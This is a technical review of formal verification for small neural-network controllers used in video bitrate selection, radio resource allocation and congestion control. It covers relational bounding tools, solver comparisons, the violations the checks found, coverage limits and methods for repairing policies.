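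Suppose such a condition requires y₁ in the small network to be at least 0.45. The network can only subtract from x, so x must also be at least 0.45. This raises the lower bound on the ReLU's input, x − 0.5, from −0.5 to −0.05, so straight lines can enclose the ReLU's graph more closely. A query for a pair of Pensieve's actions has ten such conditions.

Gurobi and Alpha-Beta-CROWN differ mainly in how much work they do before each split. Gurobi solves a full linear program, which gives tight bounds but becomes slow for large networks. Alpha-Beta-CROWN uses bound propagation, which gives looser bounds but takes much less computation and can process many parts of the problem in parallel. The diffRL study ran its experiments on a server with a 2.4-gigahertz processor and gave Gurobi 28 threads.

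### Bounding the difference directly

Solvers that relax the ReLUs in each copy separately can lose much of the connection between the copies. That is why the fractional version of the small example allows y to fall by 0.55, when it can really fall by only 0.1. That version lets the second ReLU's output be too high while the first one's is correct, although their inputs differ by at most 0.1.

Relational methods add variables for the differences between corresponding neurons. In the example, the inputs to the two ReLUs are x − 0.5 and x + s − 0.5. Their difference is s, because constants cancel, as they do in every layer. Since a ReLU never decreases and never rises faster than its input, the difference between the ReLU outputs lies between 0 and s. y₂ − y₁ equals s minus twice this difference, so it lies between −s and s. This gives the true minimum of −0.1 without any splits.

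If s can have either sign, the bounds are less exact. Let Δv be the difference between the ReLU inputs, with bounds l < 0 < u, and let Δr be the difference between the outputs. RaVeN, a relational verifier from 2024, uses two straight lines:

l(u − Δv)/(u − l) ≤ Δr ≤ u(Δv − l)/(u − l)

For s between −0.1 and 0.1, this becomes 0.5Δv − 0.05 ≤ Δr ≤ 0.5Δv + 0.05. Equal inputs must give equal outputs, but the formula allows the outputs to differ by up to 0.05 in either direction. Such errors can build up over many neurons and layers until RaVeN can no longer prove a rule that is true.

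Fukuda and colleagues reduce these errors with a tool called SABRE, which they presented in August 2026. SABRE splits a problem according to whether Δv is positive or negative for a chosen neuron. Δr lies between 0 and Δv if Δv is positive, and between Δv and 0 if it is negative. In both cases, equal inputs now give equal outputs. In the team's toy network, splitting on the state of one ReLU narrowed the bounds on the output difference to −0.15 and 0.15. Splitting on the sign of that ReLU's Δv instead narrowed them to −0.067 and 0.15.

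SABRE first runs RaVeN on the whole problem. If the bounds are too wide to prove the rule, it takes the pair of inputs that seems to break the rule and runs the real network on them. If the violation is real, the search ends. Otherwise, SABRE splits the problem in two and puts both parts in a queue. To choose the neuron to split on, it uses the dual of the linear program, a related problem whose objective also bounds the output difference. This objective is a sum with separate terms for each neuron, so SABRE can estimate with little computation how much each possible split would improve the bound.

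The method is incomplete because knowing the sign of a difference does not determine whether either ReLU is active. Suppose x in the small example ranges from 0 to 0.42. The output still never falls, but the second ReLU can now be in either state. Linear bounds on both ReLUs and on their difference allow a fall of about 0.017, although splitting on the state of the second ReLU would prove the rule. Splitting on the sign of the difference between the ReLU inputs does not tighten these bounds, because that difference is s, which is never negative here.

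Despite this limitation, SABRE did well in most of the experiments, which covered 817 global robustness problems for an aircraft collision-avoidance network and four sets of image classifiers. RaVeN alone solved 115. SABRE solved 204 more, while two versions that split on the states of individual ReLUs solved 93 and 98 more. The gap was widest for the collision-avoidance network, where SABRE solved 67 additional problems and the other versions solved 12 and 9. With 305 neurons, that network is the closest of the five to a small controller. Even so, about 61% of all the problems remained unsolved within time limits of 7 minutes to 2 hours.

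For one set of image classifiers, splitting on individual ReLUs worked better than SABRE. The two methods that split this way solved 28 and 31 additional problems, while SABRE solved 23. SABRE fell behind on the smallest input changes, where it solved 5 problems and the alternatives each solved 16. With changes three times as large, SABRE solved 8 and the alternatives 4 each. Fukuda and colleagues explain that small input changes already produce narrow bounds on the differences, so a split can't tighten them much.

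SABRE's advantage also depends on how many inputs can change. On 45 test problems, the three versions solved between 39 and 41 when an eighth of the inputs could change. When all inputs could change, SABRE solved 24 and the others 15 and 17. If the same pattern holds for controllers, SABRE's approach should help more with robustness rules, which let every feature change, than with monotonicity rules, which usually let only one or a few change.

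SABRE bounds the change in a single output, not in the argmax, so applying it to Pensieve or CMARS would take further work. A solver would still have to check the margin between the actions in every forbidden pair, as it would with a Lipschitz bound on the logits. SABRE is a better fit for Aurora, which has a single continuous output.

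## What the checks found in three controllers

Zangooei and colleagues checked one small network in 2023 and seven more in the diffRL study of 2026. All eight broke at least one of their rules.

### The first CMARS network

The 2023 test used a version of CMARS with one hidden layer of 32 neurons and 30 allocation levels. Only the channel compensation rule held, meaning that a weaker radio signal never reduced the slice's allocation. The contention rule failed in what Zangooei and colleagues describe as an important corner case missing from the training data. The robustness rule failed too, because a change of at most 0.0001 in the inputs moved the allocation by 16 blocks out of 30.

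The 16 matters more than the 0.0001, because any change, however small, can cross a boundary that two distant actions share.

The monotonicity rules in this test covered feature changes of any size and tolerated no movement of the allocation in the wrong direction. The proof of channel compensation is therefore stronger than any monotonicity proof in the diffRL study, which tolerated moves of up to 15 blocks the wrong way in networks with 30 levels. The failure of the contention rule, however, is weaker evidence of a fault, because a single block in the wrong direction was enough to break the rule.

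### Pensieve during and after training

All the diffRL checks used ε = 0.01 and a limit of 600 seconds per query. For Pensieve, a change of three or more levels counted as a violation. Zangooei and colleagues trained both sizes of Pensieve network (27,142 and 103,174 parameters) and saved each at six stages between its random starting weights and 150,000 training steps.

They checked each saved network at several levels of coverage. At 60% coverage, every feature keeps the middle 60% of its range and loses a fifth at each end. At this level, the solvers proved five of the six queries for rebuffering avoidance and ten of the twelve for robustness in both fully trained networks. Wider ranges gave these results:

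| Fully trained network | Coverage | Rebuffering avoidance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 80% | 2 safe, 1 unsafe, 3 unknown | 2 safe, 2 unsafe, 8 unknown |
| Larger | 80% | 3 safe, 1 unsafe, 2 unknown | 6 safe, 2 unsafe, 4 unknown |
| Larger | 100% | 2 safe, 1 unsafe, 3 unknown | 4 safe, 2 unsafe, 6 unknown |

Both networks violate rebuffering avoidance and robustness at 80% coverage, with at least one unsafe query for each rule. Any counterexample found at 80% also lies within the full range, so both networks violate the rules there too. A proof over a wide range also holds for any narrower range inside it.

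For capacity utilisation, later versions of the larger network had fewer violations and more proofs than early ones. However, training did not remove every violation, and some queries that were safe at one stage became unsafe later, because the reward has no term for the rule. A proof therefore applies to one set of weights, and an engineer who trains the network further has to run the check again.

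Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, measured how often networks that satisfy a property lose it with further training. They trained small networks to steer a wheeled robot past obstacles, using three algorithms with 52 random starting points each, and saved each network at five stages of training. They then checked whether the robot could get stuck turning in circles. They counted 21 cases with DDQN in which a network without this fault acquired it with more training, 10 with Reinforce, and one with PPO, which limits how much each update can change the policy.

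Training can also make a network harder to check. At 80% coverage, the solvers proved five of the six rebuffering queries for the smaller Pensieve before training, but only two at the end. Zangooei and colleagues suggest that the network's decision boundaries become more complex during training. An untrained network may pass because its output hardly responds to its input, so the proofs don't show that it is a good controller.

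The two sizes of Pensieve earned nearly the same reward throughout training, but the smaller one left about 45% fewer capacity-utilisation queries unknown, which is a good argument for choosing it. For the other two rules, however, the fully trained smaller network left more queries unknown at 80% coverage than the larger one did, as the table shows.

### Large jumps in CMARS

The diffRL study checked four CMARS networks, with two or three hidden layers and 15 or 30 allocation levels, for which the smallest forbidden changes were 8 and 16 levels. For robustness, the solver that settled the most queries for each network gave these results:

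| Hidden layers | Levels | Queries | Safe | Unsafe | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 56 | 42 | 14 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 210 | 208 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 56 | 0 | 41 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 | 210 | 189 | 4 | 17 |

The most striking counterexample comes from the two-layer neural network with 30 levels. CMARS gives 3 blocks to a slice with few active devices, little traffic and no recent breaches of its promised service. After a change of at most 0.001 in each input, CMARS gives the same slice 29 blocks, so a slice that needs very little capacity would get almost all of it.

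This is also the network with the highest share of safe queries, at 99%. That share does not measure how often the policy misbehaves, although Zangooei and colleagues treat a high share as a sign that a network mostly behaves reliably. A pair of actions is automatically safe if the policy never chooses one of them. A network that uses only a few of 30 available levels would therefore score well even if it switched erratically between low and high allocations.

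The two unsafe queries are almost certainly the jump from 3 blocks to 29 and its reverse. The other 208 results prove that no change of up to 0.01 can cause other jumps, such as from 4 blocks to 29 or from 3 to 28, in this policy. The fault is therefore confined to one pair of allocations, which helps in finding its cause.

In the two-layer network with 15 levels, changing the inputs by no more than 0.01 each cut the allocation from 9 blocks to 1. The slice was moderately busy and had recently suffered breaches of its promised service, so a sudden cut would come at a bad time. The logit for 9 blocks fell from 0.705 to −0.018, a rate of at least 72 per unit of input. The switch came from this steep change in the network's output rather than from a near-tie between two scores.

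With a third hidden layer, the number of unsafe queries rose from 14 to at least 41 for the network with 15 levels, and from 2 to at least 4 for the one with 30. No solver proved any query safe for the three-layer network with 15 levels. But the number of levels made a bigger difference than the number of layers. The three-layer network with 30 levels is the largest of the four, with 3,742 parameters, and Gurobi still proved 90% of its queries. Each design has only one trained network, so chance differences between training runs could explain much of this.

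The monotonicity results for CMARS need more caution. In the two-layer network with 15 levels, Gurobi found 7 unsafe queries for contention-aware allocation, 7 for channel compensation and 14 for robustness. With 30 levels, it found 1, 1 and 2. Robustness queries come in mirrored pairs, and every monotonicity violation is also a robustness violation. With these counts, every pair of allocations that fails the robustness check must also fail both monotonicity checks, even though one concerns demand from other slices and the other concerns signal quality.

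Ties would produce this pattern. The published query allows the two copies of the network to resolve a tie differently even when their inputs are identical, so a boundary between two distant allocations would violate every rule, whatever the feature or direction. The unsafe counts for the larger Pensieve network show the same doubling.

Despite this pattern, the violations may be real, because a boundary in a space of 19 features can slope in different directions in different places and so break both rules. Zangooei and colleagues describe the monotonicity counterexamples as rare but operationally meaningful, though they give details only of robustness counterexamples. Running the policy on both inputs of each counterexample would show whether the violations are real. The 2023 check must have treated ties differently, because channel compensation held, and without a tolerance a tie between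 any two allocations would have violated it.

### Aurora at two levels of coverage

For Aurora, all three solvers proved all three rules at 70% coverage. At 100% coverage, Gurobi found a counterexample to each rule, while Marabou and Alpha-Beta-CROWN timed out. Ties cannot explain these violations, because Aurora has a single continuous output.

A violation at the threshold changes the sending rate by only about 0.6% per step, so the harm to a connection depends on whether the inputs stay in the violating region for many steps.

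The study tested only these two levels, so the rules could start to fail anywhere between 70% and 100%. The counterexamples must have at least one feature in the top or bottom 15% of its range, which is true of 96% of Aurora's input space.

### How much of the input space the proofs cover

Coverage applies to each feature separately, so the share of the whole space is much smaller. Aurora has nine features, and 70% of each gives:

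0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04

The proofs therefore cover about 4% of the volume. Six of Pensieve's 25 inputs describe the available bitrates and stay fixed, which leaves 19 that vary. At 60% coverage the share is:

0.6¹⁹ ≈ 0.00006

This is about 0.006% of the volume. Covering 80% of each feature's range would cover 1.4% of the volume, and covering half the volume would take 96% of each range.

These figures do not measure how often a deployed policy would receive an input inside the box, because much of the volume consists of combinations that cannot occur and because features tend to move together. If Pensieve's eight throughput readings were independent and evenly spread, all eight would fall in the middle 60% of their range only 1.7% of the time. But on a steady connection the readings are nearly equal, so if one is in the middle, the others probably are too.

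However, coverage calculated this way can exclude ordinary conditions, because some features are normally at the edge of their range. Aurora's share of acknowledged packets is close to 1 on a healthy connection. If the range for that share is 0 to 1, 70% coverage runs from 0.15 to 0.85, so the proofs apply only when at least 15% of packets go unacknowledged in each of the last three steps. Trimming the bottom of the range for Aurora's latency ratio similarly excludes uncongested links, where the ratio is at its minimum of 1.

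Pensieve's previous bitrate is another example. On a scale from 300 to 4300 kilobits per second, 80% coverage runs from 700 to 3900, so the proofs don't cover any decision that follows a segment at the lowest or highest bitrate. A scale starting at zero would exclude the same two bitrates. If a viewer's connection were good enough to watch at 4300 throughout, the proofs would not cover any decision after the first segment.

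The missing edges also include situations where mistakes have serious consequences. If the buffer feature runs from 0 to 60 seconds, 60% coverage starts at 12 seconds and 80% coverage starts at 6. A wrong choice with 3 seconds of video left, which is outside both ranges, can stop playback, whereas a viewer with 30 seconds left may not notice it.

In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) searched for network conditions under which a learned controller does much worse than the best of several conventional algorithms. When bandwidth dropped, Pensieve tended to choose bitrates that the connection could not sustain, which is a reason to look closely at low throughput. In the worst conditions they found, Pensieve and two other controllers fell 43% to 64% short of achievable performance.

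Trimming every feature's range equally makes solvers easier to compare, but an engineer preparing a controller for use would probably choose the ranges differently. One check could cover low throughput and buffer levels from 0 to 10 seconds, with narrow ranges for the remaining features. That region might have a tiny volume, but a proof there would be more useful than one for the middle of every range. The diffRL tool allows this because it takes a separate range for each input.

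### Which solver settled the queries

No solver was best for all three controllers. For Pensieve, the study could use only Gurobi and Alpha-Beta-CROWN. Of the capacity-utilisation queries that were settled, about 60% for the larger network and about 35% for the smaller one were settled by only one of the two solvers. Using just one solver would have left many more queries unsettled.

For CMARS, the study used all three. Gurobi settled every query for both two-layer networks. The other solvers did better by comparison on some deeper networks, as the numbers of settled robustness queries show:

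| CMARS network | Queries | Marabou | Gurobi | Alpha-Beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 15 levels | 56 | 25 | 56 | 48 |
| 3 layers, 15 levels | 56 | 41 | 24 | 17 |
| 3 layers, 30 levels | 210 | 173 | 193 | 188 |

Marabou's lead on the middle network came entirely from counterexamples, since no solver proved any of those queries safe. On the last network, Marabou and Gurobi each found 4 violations and Alpha-Beta-CROWN found 2. Gurobi produced the most proofs. Zangooei and colleagues write that Alpha-Beta-CROWN finished every query for this network, but their counts include 22 unknown results for robustness.

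Some unknowns could be settled without more computing time. For the first network in the table, Marabou found 13 unsafe robustness queries. Because 13 is odd, swapping the two inputs of one counterexample should show that a fourteenth query is unsafe, if both inputs lie within the operational range.

These results differ from the ranking in the field's annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alpha-Beta-CROWN came first of seven ranked tools, which did not include Marabou. The competition's networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, so a tool needs to handle large networks to win. CMARS has a few thousand parameters, and at that size Gurobi's tighter calculations can be worth the extra time.

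Hardware may also have limited Alpha-Beta-CROWN's results. Its developers designed it to run on graphics processors and chose a machine with one for the 2025 competition. Zangooei and colleagues mention only a conventional processor in their experiments. If they used no graphics processor, the 600-second limit would have disadvantaged Alpha-Beta-CROWN more than the other two tools.

The unknowns are therefore partly due to the tools and time available. The diffRL study did not include NeuralSAT and PyRAT, which came second and third in the 2025 competition. Alpha-Beta-CROWN has also improved. Kaulen and colleagues describe a new method that discards parts of the input range as soon as the tool has ruled them out, which cut the running time by more than half on one type of control problem. The competition also includes six networks for choosing video bitrates, and monotonicity is one of the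 rules they are checked against, so developers have a reason to improve their tools on problems like Pensieve's.

A search that follows the network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each input, can look for violations with less computation. Amir and colleagues compared this with Marabou on their navigation networks. Marabou found 2,126 violations of the collision rules and the gradient search found 1,421, a third fewer. The gradient search also cannot prove that a rule holds, but any violation it finds is real, so it could be a sensible first step before a long run of queries.

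### What eight trained networks can show

A confirmed counterexample proves that the network in which a solver found it violates the property being checked. The eight networks also show that a policy can earn a good reward and still contain very large jumps. They are much weaker evidence of how common such faults are in other controllers or which design choices cause them.

Zangooei and colleagues chose the three controllers, and five of the eight networks are versions of one they had developed themselves, so the eight are not a random sample of small control networks. Even if they were, eight failures out of eight would show, with 95% confidence, only that more than about 69% of such networks fail.

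Failures seem to be common in larger collections of trained networks, and their frequency seems to vary widely between training runs. Amir and colleagues checked 780 navigation networks against six rules, three about collisions and three about getting stuck. All the networks had reached their target in at least 96% of training attempts, but 778 broke at least one rule. The other two were trained with PPO, and one of them required twice as much distance from obstacles as the other did before it would move forward.

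These rules were demanding in a different way from those for Pensieve or CMARS. The collision rules, for example, required the robot never to drive into an obstacle directly ahead when it could turn, whatever its sensors showed in other directions. The 99.7% failure rate therefore can't be applied to video streaming, but it shows that a high success rate in training is poor evidence that a network obeys a rule at every input.

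*Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation* (2021) isolates the effect of chance more directly by comparing networks that were trained with the same algorithm and earned similar rewards, but started from different random seeds. On one safety property, the average violation rate was about 9.3 for the first seed, 5.3 for the second and zero for the third.

Differences of this size could easily account for the gap between two-layer and three-layer CMARS networks, or for some of the gap between the two sizes of Pensieve. To separate the effect of a design from random variation between training runs, a study would have to train each design many times and compare the spread of results. The CMARS queries are quick enough to make this possible for the two-layer networks, for which Gurobi resolved every query.

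## Making a policy satisfy the properties

A counterexample shows that a policy violates a property but not how to fix it. Zangooei and colleagues left repair to future work and suggested three methods: training on the counterexamples, penalising violations during training, and building monotonicity into the network's structure. Other researchers have tried versions of all three, mostly on other systems, and some have replaced the neural network with a decision tree that people can read.

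### Retraining on counterexamples

The most direct remedy is a loop. A solver searches for counterexamples, training adjusts the weights until the policy handles all those found so far, and the solver searches again. If the loop ends because a complete verifier finds no more counterexamples, the property holds. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) proves that the loop always ends for some simple models, such as linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons. For ReLU networks, it can run forever if the property covers an unbounded set of inputs. It is still unknown whether the loop always ends for networks with bounded inputs, as controllers have.

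Boetius and colleagues also showed that the loop can fail to end when it trains on arbitrary counterexamples, so training on the worst violation is better in theory. In their experiments on aircraft collision-avoidance and digit-recognition networks, however, stopping at the first counterexample consistently gave faster repairs. Finding the worst one often saved some rounds of training, but the search usually took more time than it saved.

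If a rule concerns a whole trajectory, judging one decision requires simulating everything that follows it. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose training a second network, a safety critic, to predict whether a state will lead to harm. Because the critic can be wrong, their method repairs it along with the policy. They have not yet tested the method, and they note that it could cycle forever unless training keeps including earlier failures.

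Monotonicity and robustness rules do not need a critic, since a program can directly compute the two decisions that make up a violation. Suppose Pensieve chooses level 5 at x, where the logit for level 5 exceeds the next highest by 0.3, and level 2 at x + s, where the margin is only 0.1. Training could reduce the smaller margin until the second decision changes. It would change that decision because it is easier to change, even if level 5 was the mistake, since the rule does not specify which decision is wrong.

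Robustness violations are also hard to remove one at a time. In the CMARS network that jumps from 3 blocks to 29, the input regions that produce these two allocations share a boundary. Retraining on one pair of inputs may only shift the boundary slightly, and the solver will then find another pair beside it. To satisfy the rule, training has to make the network choose intermediate allocations in a band along the whole boundary.

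Counterexamples can still be a useful training signal. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) trained decision trees for two standard control tasks and checked them against a model of the environment. When a check failed, the method traced the failure back to earlier states and started about half of the new training episodes there. In one task, a car must build up speed to escape a valley. In 53 of 60 runs, the method turned an unsafe policy into one that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every permitted starting position. In the other task, where a cart balances a pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, well short of the target of 200. The same loop without counterexamples also improved the policies, but it needed ten rounds to get as far as the full method did in two.

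König and colleagues also kept a retrained policy only if it did at least as well in the check as the one it replaced. This precaution makes sense for controllers like Pensieve, where further training made some safe queries unsafe. An engineer could require every previously safe query to remain safe before accepting a new version.

Retraining carries this risk because each weight can affect decisions across much of the input space. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, ReachECO, that avoids it by patching the controller instead. The controllers divide the inputs into a finite number of cells and assign one action to each, so a repair can change the action in a few cells and leave the rest unchanged. ReachECO works backwards from a failure to find a step at which a different action would still have prevented it.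 The method always terminates, but it may not find a repair.

Patches are less convenient for monotonicity rules because these rules compare neighbouring cells. Suppose four cells with rising throughput have bitrate levels 4, 4, 2 and 3, and the rule forbids any drop. Raising the third cell to 4 removes the drop from 4 to 2 but creates a new one from 4 to 3, so the fourth cell has to change too.

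### Putting the verifier in the training loop

A verdict of safe or unsafe doesn't show how close a policy is to satisfying a rule. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) presents Reintrainer, which measures this by searching for the strictest version of the rule that the current network satisfies. If an output should stay above 0, for example, the solver might prove that it stays above −5 after one round of training and above −2 after the next. Reintrainer uses the remaining gap to set penalties in the reward and repeats the process until it has proved every rule. On six standard control tasks, its policies earned more reward and satisfied the rules better than those from an earlier method that also alternated between training and verification.

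Certified training makes the verifier's bounds part of the training objective. Networks trained this way can be easier to verify. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a quadrotor model that took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

Canopy, which its developers first called C3, applies this idea to congestion control. It builds on Orca, a controller that combines a neural network with the standard algorithm TCP CUBIC. CUBIC calculates a congestion window, which limits how much unacknowledged data can be in transit, and the network adjusts it. The developers trained one model on a pair of rules about delay and another on a rule about noise:

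- If recent queuing delays were all high (0.75 to 1 on a normalised scale), the window must not grow. If they were all low (0 to 0.25), it must not shrink.
- An error of up to 5% in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1%.

The delay rules are region properties, and the noise rule is a local robustness property around each input that the controller receives.

To check a rule, Canopy uses interval propagation, which calculates lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value. Suppose a neuron computes 2u − v, where u lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and v between 0.1 and 0.3. Its lower bound is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and its upper bound is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Repeating this for each layer gives an interval that contains every possible output. This interval is often wider than the true range of outputs, so Canopy splits the range of delays into parts and checks each one separately,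 using five parts during training and 50 during evaluation.

Each part receives a score equal to the share of its output interval that the rule allows. If the window could change by anything from −6 to +2 packets and must not grow, the score is 6/8 = 0.75. An interval entirely within the allowed range scores 1, and one entirely outside it scores 0. The training reward combines these scores with Orca's usual reward:

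(1 − λ)R + λR_verifier

R is the usual reward, R_verifier is the reward from the scores, and λ sets the balance between them. The best model in the C3 evaluation used λ = 0.25.

The score gives useful partial credit, but it does not measure the size of the worst violation. If the interval runs from −30 to +2 instead, the score rises to 0.94, although the window can still grow by 2 packets. The usual reward limits this problem, since needless cuts to the window waste capacity. An interval entirely outside the allowed range scores 0 whether it misses by 1 packet or 100.

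The C3 evaluation compared the trained models with Orca on 22 emulated network traces. Adding random errors of up to 5% to the measured queuing delay reduced the use of available bandwidth by as much as 18% with Orca and by at most 2% with the model trained on the noise rule.

The model trained on the delay rules also kept queues shorter. Its 95th-percentile delay was 7–38% lower than Orca's on links with small buffers and 29–78% lower on links with large ones. It used slightly more bandwidth than Orca with small buffers. On fast-changing links with large buffers, it used 7.5% less, because it did not speed up until the queue had drained below the threshold in the rule.

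A step counts as fully certified if interval propagation proves that all 50 parts satisfy the rule. C3 fully certified 50–66% of steps for the high-delay rule, 2.2 to 3.6 times Orca's share, and 62–71% for the low-delay rule, 1.8 to 6.5 times Orca's share. For the noise rule, C3 fully certified 44–70% of steps and Orca fewer than 5%. Some of the remaining steps may also satisfy the rules, because interval propagation can fail to prove a true statement.

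Even a fully certified step covers little of the input space, because the check varies only the queuing delays and fixes every other feature at the value the controller observed at that moment. A certificate might show that the window would not grow under any high delay at the current throughput and loss rate, but it would not show this for a different throughput. The diffRL checks let all features vary across their operational ranges, so a proof there covers far more inputs.

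During Orca's training, its verifier reward fell as its usual reward rose. Training for performance alone therefore made the controller less compliant with the delay rules, which is a good argument for including those rules in the reward.

### Monotonicity by construction

A suitable network structure can guarantee monotonicity whatever values training gives to the weights. Suppose each layer computes φ(Wx + b), where no entry of W is negative and φ is an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU. Take two inputs with x ≤ x′ in every feature. Since W(x′ − x) is then at least zero in every component:

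Wx + b ≤ Wx′ + b, and therefore φ(Wx + b) ≤ φ(Wx′ + b)

The outputs of the first layer are in the same order as the inputs, and the same argument applies to every later layer, so the network's output never falls when any feature rises. If the output should fall as a feature rises, an engineer can reverse that feature's sign before it enters the network.

This would suit Aurora, which has a single continuous output. If the mean never falls as the acknowledged share rises or as the latency ratio falls, Aurora satisfies both of its monotonicity rules over the full range. A solver found violations over that range in the trained network. The mean need not move in a fixed direction as the latency gradient changes, so an ordinary network could process the gradient first and pass the result to the monotone network as another input.

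A ReLU network with non-negative weights can represent only convex functions, so its output at the midpoint between two inputs is never above the average of its outputs at those inputs. Suppose a score should be 0 at a throughput t of 0, 0.8 at 0.5 and 1 at 1. The average of the scores at the two ends is 0.5, so no such network can produce 0.8 in the middle. Adding neurons with the mirrored activation min(x, 0) solves the problem. The function 0.4t + 0.6 + 1.2 × min(t − 0.5, 0) has no negative weights and passes through all three points. A 2023 architecture by Runje and Shankaranarayana mixes both kinds of activation function for this reason.

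*Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (Kitouni, Nolte and Williams, 2023) describes another architecture, which allows negative weights. It limits the change in the network's output g to at most K per unit of feature xᵢ, then adds K × xᵢ to g. As xᵢ rises, the sum therefore never falls, and it rises by at most 2K per unit.

#### From a monotone score to a monotone action

Monotone logits alone do not make the chosen action monotone. Suppose a policy chooses between a low and a high bitrate by taking the larger logit, and throughput t lies between 0 and 1. The low bitrate's logit is 2t and the high bitrate's is t + 0.5, so both rise with throughput. The policy chooses the high bitrate at t = 0, where the logits are 0 and 0.5, but the low bitrate at t = 1, where they are 2 and 1.5. The chosen bitrate falls because the low bitrate's logit rises faster.

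The differences between logits have to be monotone instead. A network can ensure this by computing the logits one after another:

Lₖ₊₁(x) = Lₖ(x) + gₖ(x)

Each gₖ is a monotone network, and L₁ can be any function. If action a has a higher logit than a lower action b at x, the difference between their logits is the sum of the functions gₖ between b and a. None of these functions falls as the features rise, so a's logit stays above b's at any higher input. The construction applies the increasing-differences condition of Topkis's theorem to the logits.

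This construction does not make the policy robust. In the earlier example with logits 1 − t, 0.4 and t, each difference between neighbouring logits rises with t, yet the policy jumps straight from the lowest bitrate to the highest at t = 0.5.

Choosing the action by comparing a single score with ordered thresholds prevents such jumps. For Pensieve, one monotone network would compute a score g(x), and five thresholds t₁ < t₂ < … < t₅ would divide its range into six intervals, one per bitrate. A higher input never lowers the score, so it never lowers the bitrate. This satisfies the strictest form of the rule, with no tolerance and for input increases of any size.

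Thresholds can also guarantee robustness. If changing every feature by up to ε moves the score by at most Kε, and neighbouring thresholds are more than Kε apart, no such change can cross two thresholds. With K = 4 and ε = 0.01, the score moves by at most 0.04, so if thresholds are 0.05 apart, the bitrate changes by at most one level. In a ReLU network with non-negative weights, an engineer can compute a valid K by treating every neuron as active and multiplying the weight matrices, so neither rule needs a solver.

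The agent can explore during training by adding random noise to the score before comparing it with the thresholds. However, the design prevents some strategies. For example, Pensieve learned to jump directly from 300 to 1850 kilobits per second under the reward for high-definition video, which it could not do with separate thresholds and a continuous score.

Even if a rule is badly chosen, a guarantee by construction enforces it everywhere. For example, a network that is increasing in both of the last two throughput readings cannot compute the earlier trend forecast, 2T₁ − T₂, because the forecast falls as T₂ rises. One remedy is to give the network T₁ and the trend D = T₁ − T₂ instead. The forecast is then T₁ + D, which rises with both inputs. Raising T₁ while keeping D fixed now raises both readings by the same amount.

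#### Certificates and mixed-monotone networks

Sign constraints on weights date back to the 1990s. In 2020, two methods sought to avoid them by using solvers. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues trained an ordinary network with a penalty for falling outputs and increased the penalty until a solver could prove monotonicity. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* combines training on counterexamples with a correction at prediction time. The correction replaces the network's output at x with, for example, the highest output at any input no greater than x in the monotone features. Raising x in those features can only add to this set of inputs, so the corrected output cannot fall.

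In the four-cell example, this correction turns levels 4, 4, 2 and 3 into 4, 4, 4 and 4. It only ever raises levels, which is risky for bitrates. The opposite correction takes the lowest output at that input or any higher one. It gives 2, 2, 2 and 3, which protects playback but lowers picture quality. Both corrections need a search at every prediction, which may be too slow for a controller that makes many decisions per second.

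Some functions should not be monotone at all, but a monotone structure can still make them easier to verify. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build a network as the difference of two monotone networks, f = f₊ − f₋. If every feature lies between a lower corner l and an upper corner u, the output must lie in this interval:

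f₊(l) − f₋(u) ≤ f(x) ≤ f₊(u) − f₋(l)

Two evaluations of the network therefore give bounds on all its outputs. How tight they are depends on how the function is split. The function 1 − |x − 1| rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 2. One way of writing it as a difference gives bounds of −2 and 2, and another gives −1 and 1. No split gives a narrower interval, because the width must be at least the total of all rises and falls, which is 2 here.

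Fingerhut and colleagues add the width of this interval to the training loss, so the network learns a good split. For a one-input function and an eight-layer network, their bounds were only 5.1% wider than those from α-CROWN, one of the strongest bounding methods, and were about 20,600 times faster to compute. Ordinary interval propagation gives the same bounds for these networks but takes about ten times longer than their method.

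A mixed-monotone network's output can be bounded with little computation, but the network is not guaranteed to be monotone or robust. An input range as wide as a controller's would still have to be split into smaller boxes to get useful bounds. An engineer could guarantee monotonicity in one feature by leaving that feature out of f₋. If only f₊ receives throughput, for example, the output cannot fall when throughput rises, but it can still move in either direction when other features change. Fingerhut and colleagues tested their method only on regression tasks, so its effect on reinforcement-learning policies is unknown.

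### Replacing the network with a decision tree

A decision tree can serve as the policy itself, choosing an action by checking conditions such as whether the buffer holds more than 8 seconds of video. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama presented in 2018, trains a tree to copy a neural network. It lets the tree control the system because the tree's mistakes lead to states that the network would rarely encounter. In each state the tree reaches, the network supplies the action it would have taken. VIPER adds these examples to its data and trains a new tree, giving more weight to states in which a wrong action would lose a lot of reward.

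Decision trees are much easier to check than neural networks. Each leaf assigns one action to a whole box of inputs, so a monotonicity or robustness violation is a pair of leaves whose actions form a forbidden combination and whose boxes are close enough together. For Pensieve's capacity-utilisation rule, two boxes are close enough if their intervals overlap in every feature except throughput, and a rise in throughput of at most 0.01 can move an input from one box to the other. A tree with 200 leaves has 40,000 ordered pairs, and comparing them across 25 features takes about a million simple operations. An ordinary computer can do this in well under a second and always gets a definite answer.

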